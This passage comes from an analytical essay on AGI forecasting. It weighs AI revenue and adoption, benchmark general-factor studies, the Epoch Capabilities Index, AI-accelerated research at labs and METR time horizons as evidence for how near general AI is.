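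Faster coding does not necessarily mean much more software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck formula gives a 30% rise in releases if coding became 2.8 times as fast and makes up about 36% of the tasks involved in a release. The other tasks might include deciding what to build and testing it. Downloads depend on what users want, which faster coding does not change.

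Surveys of companies provide the clearest evidence of slow adoption. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026. A firm can count as a user after trying AI for a single task, and most firms had not done even that. Narayanan and Kapoor found that counts of individual users can also overstate how much people use AI. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

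Larger companies are adopting AI faster, but they have seen little benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The J-curve predicts this for its early years, but companies would report the same thing if the agents were not very good.

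### Not general yet, but how far away?

Low revenue is strong evidence that nobody is yet selling AGI of the kind Patel describes. If an AI able to do 95% of knowledge-work jobs had been available for a year or two, AI revenue below 1% of knowledge workers' wages would be very surprising, even allowing for low prices and cautious managers. We would expect low revenue if no such system existed. Low revenue is weaker evidence against AGI defined by cognitive ability, because a system could match an educated adult on many mental tests and still be a poor employee.

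Low revenue is much weaker evidence about how far away AGI is. Whether AGI is three years away or thirty, today's models would still fail at some essential parts of most jobs, and companies would still need people to do those parts. The bottleneck table shows how output could stay modest until quite late and then rise quickly. Speeding up half of all tasks can at most double output, while speeding up 99% of them could multiply it by 100.

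Patel expects AGI within a decade or two. He argues that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so anyone who compares a model with the median worker will overestimate what it can earn. He adds that the impact might be explosive once models match the top performers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a technology whose effects are gradual at first can still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

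Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be a sudden jump, because each industry has its own obstacles and people will move to tasks that AI has not yet automated. Freelance work may be the best place to test this disagreement, since it has few organisational obstacles. If models succeeded on most projects in the Remote Labor Index at a low price and clients kept hiring as many freelancers as before, slow adoption would be the better explanation. If clients switched to AI within months, Patel would be right that companies buy capable AI quickly once it exists.

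## Does success at useful tasks predict general ability?

Weak results at work are evidence that today's models lack something, but when a program does something impressive, people often call it a first step toward AGI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticised this habit in the 1960s as the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Dreyfus described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum toward AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

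In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applied the argument to modern AI. She found that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as first steps. She thinks the supposed continuum from narrow to general AI breaks down at common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

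A monkey that climbs a tree to reach the moon does make progress in one sense, because it ends up closer. The LessWrong post *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* makes the same point about climbing Mount Everest. The summit is only 9 km up and the moon is about 384,000 km away, but the real problem is that the climber can't go any higher. A rocket at 9 km is no closer to the moon than the climber, but it is a much better sign that a landing is coming because it can keep going.

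The first-step fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, so pointing it out doesn't prove that a particular system leads nowhere. Anyone who calls a system a step toward AGI still needs some reason to think its method will extend to other abilities. The post also warns against the opposite mistake of tackling a hard problem directly when work on neighbouring problems would gradually make it manageable.

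The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explained that people easily make the mistake of inferring general competence from an AI system's success at one task because they constantly judge other people this way. If a stranger gives us clear directions, we assume he can also tell us how to pay on the bus. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer any questions. They were still very valuable to search engines, partly because a search engine shows several results and lets the user choose.

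Chatbots that accept pictures can now answer questions like these, but developers achieved this by building a different kind of system. Brooks was right that a system's correct caption was no evidence that it could answer the other questions.

### Five narrow successes

Deep Blue was useful mainly as publicity for IBM, although later chess programs help players train. Brooks points out that Deep Blue could not adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can.

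Expert systems, which became popular in industry in the early 1980s, had more practical value. Their developers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules, for example for choosing the parts of a computer order. The rules worked on familiar cases but often failed on new ones. Mitchell explains that the specialists had also relied on common sense, which they didn't think to mention and nobody had programmed. Funding fell sharply at the end of the decade.

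Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, recalls in *AGI Progress Report* that IBM's marketers described computers operating at something like the level of a human mind and promised that people could use Watson for "all sorts of applications". Watson was very good at finding a fact that matched a clue, but deciding how to treat a patient is a different task, and in 2022 IBM sold much of the health business it had built under Watson's name.

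Self-driving cars have perhaps the longest record of failed forecasts. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns presented a vehicle that drove itself on a German motorway at 90 km/h. Mitchell cites a 2015 headline predicting that drivers would sit permanently in the back seat from 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Neither prediction came true. Software that could handle ordinary motorway traffic was useful to drivers, but the skill did not carry over to unusual situations, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light.

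In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks used this record to argue that AGI could not arrive before fully self-driving cars, because a system with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive. For a date, he relied on Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and expected driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread. The argument works only if AGI has to include driving, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition. The date was also doubtful, because Brooks treated a forecast about adoption as one about capability. A reader pointed out that Urmson expected small deployments within five years, and Brooks replied that those cars would work only in limited areas.

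Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since carried paying passengers without a safety driver in several American cities. The service is useful, but it isn't much evidence that AGI is near. Brooks thought a car could drive without human-level general intelligence.

AlphaFold has been the clearest success of the five, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Even AlphaFold 3 works only on molecules. Its makers had set out to solve a problem in biology, so this limit was not a failure.

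These five cases are not a random sample, and critics naturally remember successes that led to disappointment. But the systems are very different, and none developed broad abilities. Mitchell notes, however, that the deep learning behind AlphaFold and chatbots is also used in speech recognition and machine translation. A method can therefore be general even when most products made with it are narrow.

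The record also provides little evidence about general-purpose models. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI*, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow until very recently. Mitchell's third example, GPT-3, may have been more like the rocket, because its successors could do many more things.

### Do a model's abilities rise together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, explained it. The average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

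Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in 591 language models, using 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor, which is a single number for each model's overall ability, accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

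Other studies have found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75% of the variation across eight Danish-language tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) repeated the analysis for different periods to see whether the pattern was changing.

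| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the fall from 92% to 64% reflects the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning, but he warns that the samples are too small to confirm this. With only four models, one factor would explain a large share of the variation by chance even if the tests were unrelated.

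The number of factors also depends on the tests and models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study led by Ryan Burnell that found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement as a sign that researchers don't yet have a broad enough set of tests to determine the structure of AI ability.

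### Why the scores might rise together

The pattern could appear even if learning one subject never helped a model with another. Suppose one company trains a model on ten times as much text as its rival, including ten times as much on both law and chemistry. Its model will probably do better in both subjects. Across many such models, scores in law and chemistry will rise together because some models were trained on more text than others.

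Model size seems to explain part of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and a model's number of parameters, the values it learns during training. In the three-factor study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Neither correlation is high enough for parameter count to explain the whole pattern, but bigger models often get more data and computing power too, so these results don't rule out a broader effect of scale.

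Time can have a similar effect. Almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2020, whatever the test. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between benchmarks when the data are sparse and cover many years. The warning applies to its own finding that the median correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category.

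A new model that does unusually well in law will probably do well in chemistry too, whether the reason is a general ability or a large training budget. But there is less reason to expect this pattern to extend to abilities that developers neither train nor test. For example, Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability and declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

A general factor shows that individuals who are better at one thing tend to be better at others. This can be true at any level of ability, so a general factor also doesn't tell us how capable a system is. Researchers have found one in dogs and deer.

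It is harder to tell whether training a model on code or mathematics improves its other abilities. The cleanest test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with extra code and one without, and compare them on tasks that involve no code. Correlations between test scores across finished models are weaker evidence, and they are mixed. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a set of mathematics questions was the best single indicator of general ability. But Ilić and Gignac suggest that models good at mathematics may simply have had better training and design, which would help with other tasks too.

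Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weak, borderline significant second component in benchmark scores. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. So strength in one commercially useful area doesn't always come with strength in the others. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games may be a case where it did.

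### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses the common pattern to combine many benchmarks into one scale. A simple average wouldn't work, because developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks. An old model might score 50% on an easy test, and a far more capable new model might score 50% on a very hard one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is:

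1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises as models improve.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, with difficulties of 1 and 3. A model with a capability of 2 should score about 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. If it has taken both, its scores show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty, so we can compare an old model that took only the easier benchmark with a new one that took only the harder one. If each scored 50%, the old model's capability would be 1 and the new model's would be 3.

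A computer does this for all the models at once, choosing the numbers that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these were hard to place on the scale. The units are arbitrary, so the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

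The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but the assumption works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions account for about 81% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

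The index can't measure an ability that none of its benchmarks test. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks focus heavily on what AI already does well. It lists several abilities that benchmarks mostly don't measure, including lifelong learning, remembering particular events and judging one's own knowledge. A model's score on the index could therefore rise steadily without the model getting any better at learning a job.

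### Why abilities are still uneven

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so he has 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with details like this added.

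A system can also succeed for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified skin lesions in photographs with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Its accuracy on those pictures would have been a poor guide to how well it would work in a clinic that put a ruler in every photograph. Brooks's distinction between performance and competence therefore applies even within a single task.

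Mitchell's argument is compatible with the studies that found a general factor, because those studies compare different models, while she describes differences between tasks for one model. Suppose model A scores 90% in algebra and 40% at counting objects in pictures, and model B scores 80% and 30%. Model A is better at both tasks, which is what the factor studies measure, but each model is far better at algebra than at counting.

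Hendrycks and colleagues measure this unevenness with tests in ten domains of cognitive ability, based on a leading theory of human intelligence. Each domain contributes at most 10 percentage points to the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
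| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These results support both sides. Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, in areas as different as mathematics and hearing, and no narrow tool in the earlier record improved so broadly. But GPT-5 scored full marks in two domains and zero for storing long-term memories, which includes learning a user's preferences and remembering particular events. Storing such memories is close to the ability to learn on the job, which Patel considers essential.

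A score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work of building AGI, because the missing abilities may be much harder to produce than the existing ones. The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally. A worker who could remember nothing from one day to the next would lose only 10 points but would be unable to do most jobs. As Aguilera Briones points out, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a system to match people across the whole profile, so strengths elsewhere can't make up for such a gap.

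Both scores also predate the leading models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how unevenly models improved than of what the best ones can do now. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the unevenness to last. They argue that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, rather than gradually becoming more like a person.

### How much should a success change our minds?

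Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much to learn from a success. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods will reach AGI within ten years starts with odds of 3 to 7. After an observation, she multiplies the 3 by the likelihood ratio.

All the probabilities below are invented to show how this works. Each row starts again from 30%.

| Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the hypothesis |
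|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another narrow tool as useful as AlphaFold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 31% |
| AI revenue grows tenfold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% |
| A model learns unfamiliar jobs from brief instruction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 72% |

For revenue, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1.6 gives 4.8 to 7, a probability of about 41%. For learning unfamiliar jobs, the ratio is 6, which raises the same starting odds to 18 to 7, or 72%.

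Tenfold revenue growth is weak evidence that AGI is coming, because it is quite likely if AGI is coming but also fairly likely if it isn't. Companies could increase revenue by selling the same abilities to more customers, or by training models separately for many common tasks. The first-step fallacy amounts to treating evidence that is nearly as likely either way as if it were strong.

A system that could learn unfamiliar jobs would be stronger evidence that AGI is close, because its ability would be surprising if AGI were not close. Such a system would also be useful, so usefulness is not always weak evidence. It is weak evidence when a system without broad abilities could have been just as useful.

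The absence of usefulness can be stronger evidence than its presence. With the same invented numbers, if revenue did not grow tenfold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, and the probability would fall from 30% to about 15%. That is a larger change in percentage points than the rise to 41%.

Counting related successes as if they were independent would also be a mistake. A model that could learn unfamiliar jobs would almost certainly attract many customers, so revenue growth would add little evidence once we knew about the learning. Multiplying both likelihood ratios would raise the probability to about 80%, which is too high.

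The result depends heavily on the 0.1 in the last row. A sceptic might think developers could train a model to pick up new office jobs quickly while it still lacked other abilities that AGI needs. If she used 0.3 instead, the same observation would raise her estimate only to 46%.

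## Do useful tools speed up or slow down the development of AGI?

A useful tool may help bring about AGI, through the money it earns or the research it speeds up, even if it is poor evidence that AGI is near. It may also delay AGI if its success draws people and money away from better ideas.

### Who pays for the computers?

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. Fortune later put Amazon's plan at about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE put Alphabet's at $195 billion to $205 billion. Some of this money will go to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but many other companies are also building data centres. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI capital spending by all companies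 would be a little over $1 trillion for the year.

AI revenue covers only a small part of this investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of about $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four largest spenders plan to invest, and they also have running costs to pay. The comparison is rough because it leaves out revenue from the AI products that the four companies sell themselves. Dylan Patel also expects a large gap in 2027, with the leading AI labs earning hundreds of billions of dollars and capital spending at about $2 trillion.

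The rest of the money has to come from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, or from lenders and shareholders. Dylan Patel explains that a data-centre company usually finds a customer before building anything, then borrows against the customer's promise to pay.

The AI labs have also relied on outside money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that investors' expectations, not current revenue, largely finance the labs' budgets. This weakens the claim that useful products pay for AGI, because investors may be funding the labs in the hope of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. Still, I doubt the labs could have raised as much as they did in 2026 on that hope alone. A lender who doesn't believe in AGI can still lend against a contract with a company that has millions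 of paying customers.

Sales are also starting to pay for more of the research. Dylan Patel says a megawatt of computing power typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At that rate, each megawatt that serves customers could pay for itself and two to four others. He estimates labs use about 40% of their computing power to serve customers and 60% for research and training, and he thinks the research share is rising. These are one analyst's estimates, and the $50 million is a peak, but they show how an office worker's subscription can help pay for unrelated experiments.

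Spending on this scale also provokes opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. That is small compared with what the largest companies are spending, though it could grow.

### How much faster is AI research?

Programs that write code could speed up AI research directly, even if they were good at nothing else. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

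These percentages don't measure how much faster the research is. A model may write most of the lines while people still decide what to build and check the results. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A generous reading is that coding became eight times as fast. Research as a whole would then be less than twice as fast, by the bottleneck formula used earlier for office work, unless coding made up more than 57% of it.

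Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers the company's AI research work, not just its code. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

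The rise is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic drew the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. If the models overrated AI's contribution, every figure would be too high, although a constant bias could not by itself explain the increase. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done or how much it matters. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but those were the easiest ones, the company's research might be only slightly faster.

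Outsiders may eventually be able to check Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic has suggested that other labs could produce the same index and have third parties validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

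OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. A company chart that Willison reproduces shows daily spending per researcher on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000 per researcher, as much as many people's salaries. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on a tool it thought was useless, though managers can be wrong about what helps, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were.

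The best evidence on overall speed is more modest. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is another self-assessment, and the company's earlier ones have had problems. METR's (2026) review of the February edition found that a staff survey about the models provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. Narrow research tools are important because of that possibility.

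### Does the feedback keep itself going?

If AI speeds up research on AI, each improvement should make the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this effect would have to be to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power.

In the simplest version of their model, a more capable AI speeds up research on algorithms. Better algorithms then get more capability out of the same computers, and the resulting AI is better at research. The strength of this loop is the product of three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

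return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is less than 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points, so a gain of about 15% adds one point. If one extra point made research 15% more productive, algorithms would eventually become about 15% more efficient, which would add another point, and the process could continue indefinitely.

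One estimate is that engineers actually become about 9% more productive with each point that a model's score rises. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. A 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to almost exactly a fourfold increase.

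At 9%, an extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point, which leads to about 0.35, and so on, adding roughly 1.4 further points before the effect runs out. Feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore still more than double the benefit of an improvement.

Even 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. If research is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic's August report suggests, the same calculation gives less than 5% per point.

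But an average over the past year and a half can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think the result is a reason to doubt that such an acceleration has already begun, but I wouldn't use it to predict that one won't.

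The loop could also become self-sustaining without leading to AGI. It needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Computers can check whether a program runs faster, so developers can train models to speed up code more easily than to do work where success is hard to judge. AI might then improve quickly at optimising code but slowly at most jobs.

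Such a race could also be short. If the code that runs a model's calculations is already at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones.

METR has tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of human work. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000. At the human rate, that sum would buy an improvement of about 4%, but the AI models made only small contributions. However, people had left few improvements to find, so the models might do better on a newer problem.

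Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning after its release. A tool without general intelligence would then have helped give AI the ability that Chollet and Dwarkesh Patel think it most needs.

### Has success drawn researchers away?

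The worry that useful applications distract researchers from general intelligence is much older than ChatGPT. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described how AI researchers first aimed to give programs people's general problem-solving abilities, then shifted toward "performance programs", such as expert systems, which were very competent in one specialised area.

Nilsson did not think the work on specialised programs was wasted. He believed the field was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, as people do. Modern language models do something like this when they use a search engine or a calculator. But he was writing almost thirty years before such systems became common. Specialised work may have caused some of that delay, or researchers may have had to wait for faster computers.

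Chollet went much further in June 2024, telling Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had led the major labs to stop publishing their most advanced research and that excitement about language models had absorbed the money and attention other approaches needed. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they were exploring more directions.

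When it launched its competition, ARC Prize (2024) noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contained no technical details, that Google's report on Gemini did not explain how the model handled very long documents, and that many DeepMind researchers had moved to the Gemini project to compete with OpenAI. ARC Prize had a reason to stress the shortage of new ideas, since it was recruiting people to work on them, but these changes were real.

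The size of Chollet's estimate is harder to defend. By his own account, the leading labs had published everything four years earlier. Even if all progress toward AGI had stopped then, the loss by June 2024 would have been four years. A delay of five to ten years therefore has to include harm he expected later, so events since 2024 can count for or against his estimate.

Later results mostly count against Chollet's claim that language models delayed AGI. The best score on the original ARC puzzles rose only from 20% to 34% between 2019 and June 2024, but o3 more than doubled it within six months, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet had told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new. Whatever one thinks of Astra's training, the company he blamed for the delay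 made this progress with the approach he called an off-ramp.

An open field with a wider range of ideas might still have made the same progress sooner. We can't rerun history to check, but we can look for evidence on each part of the claim.

Ideas seem to spread between AI labs despite secrecy. If secrecy greatly slowed progress, labs without access to the leaders' methods should have fallen far behind. Dylan Patel says that the best Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, each have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of computing power, while he expects Anthropic to have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. He still thinks these labs are not that far behind, at least as far as the public can tell. However, some of them may be training on the leaders' outputs instead of rediscovering their methods.

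The claim about attention is true only if work on other approaches shrank, not just its share of a much larger field. Chollet's own comparison, taken literally, suggests that this work may have grown. If a thousand times as many people work on AI as in 2015, and only 1% work on something other than language models, that is still ten times as many people as the whole field had then. Counting researchers and the computing power available to them would be a better test than his round number, because ten times as many people might achieve little if the experiments that matter now need computers that only the big labs can afford.

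The history of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also complicates the case that useful tools slow down the development of AGI. ARC Prize cites the transformer's origins in years of machine translation research to show the value of open publication. But machine translation is a narrow and commercially useful task. If AI researchers had avoided it as a distraction from general intelligence, they might have found the transformer later.

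In September 2026 the French publication Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, much of the money now going into them is buying useful products but little progress toward AGI. That would not show that language models have delayed AGI, because much of that money might never have gone to AI research without them.

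The diversion argument would be much stronger if language models stopped getting better at learning new jobs while a different approach, with far less funding, began to overtake them. In that case, the other approach might have overtaken them sooner if investors had been less excited about chatbots.

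## How should forecasters weigh usefulness against measures of capability?

Forecasters should choose indicators that fit their question. Someone forecasting how many translators will lose their jobs by 2030 needs adoption data, because a program that no agency uses won't put anyone out of work. Adoption data isn't needed to forecast when AI will be able to do research by itself, since a company could build such a system and use it only in-house, without selling it. This is already happening to some extent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models are behind the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research.

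The best indicator also depends on what a forecaster thinks drives progress. Todd suggests that forecasters should watch for an AI that can do most remote jobs if they doubt AI will speed up its own development and expect progress to come from more revenue and computing power. On this view, revenue is a cause of progress as well as a sign of it.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | What it tracks | Leads or lags? | How it can mislead |
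|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | What customers pay AI companies | Lags capability, but can lead the computing power it pays for | Falling prices hide growing use, and trial projects can inflate sales |
| Economic growth | The output of the whole economy | Lags, perhaps by decades | Bottleneck tasks hold it back, and many other things affect it |
| Long-term interest rates | What investors expect | Should lead | Investors may be wrong, and government borrowing also moves rates |
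| Paid-task success | Whether AI's work would satisfy a client | Leads adoption | Results depend on the time, tools and instructions the AI gets |
| Time horizons | How long a task AI can finish | Lead adoption | They vary greatly with the type of task |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The common trend in many benchmarks | Leads adoption | It misses abilities that no benchmark tests |
| Novelty tests, such as ARC-AGI-3 | Learning in unfamiliar settings | Probably lead, but are too new to judge | Developers can train on similar puzzles, and the harness affects scores |

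Usefulness appears in several places in this table. Paid-task success measures capability on work that somebody wanted done, so it is often the best compromise for a forecaster interested in jobs. It indicates what work employers could hand over to AI, and adoption data show how much they have handed over.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

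In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, cutting the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Forecasts based on this trend depend on the start date chosen for it. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.8 doublings, which is 11 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months.

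METR then ran short of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. The best models of spring 2026 could finish most of METR's tasks, so a few results on the longest ones could change the estimate a lot. METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That warning was about the limits of the tasks and doesn't show that progress stopped at 16 hours.

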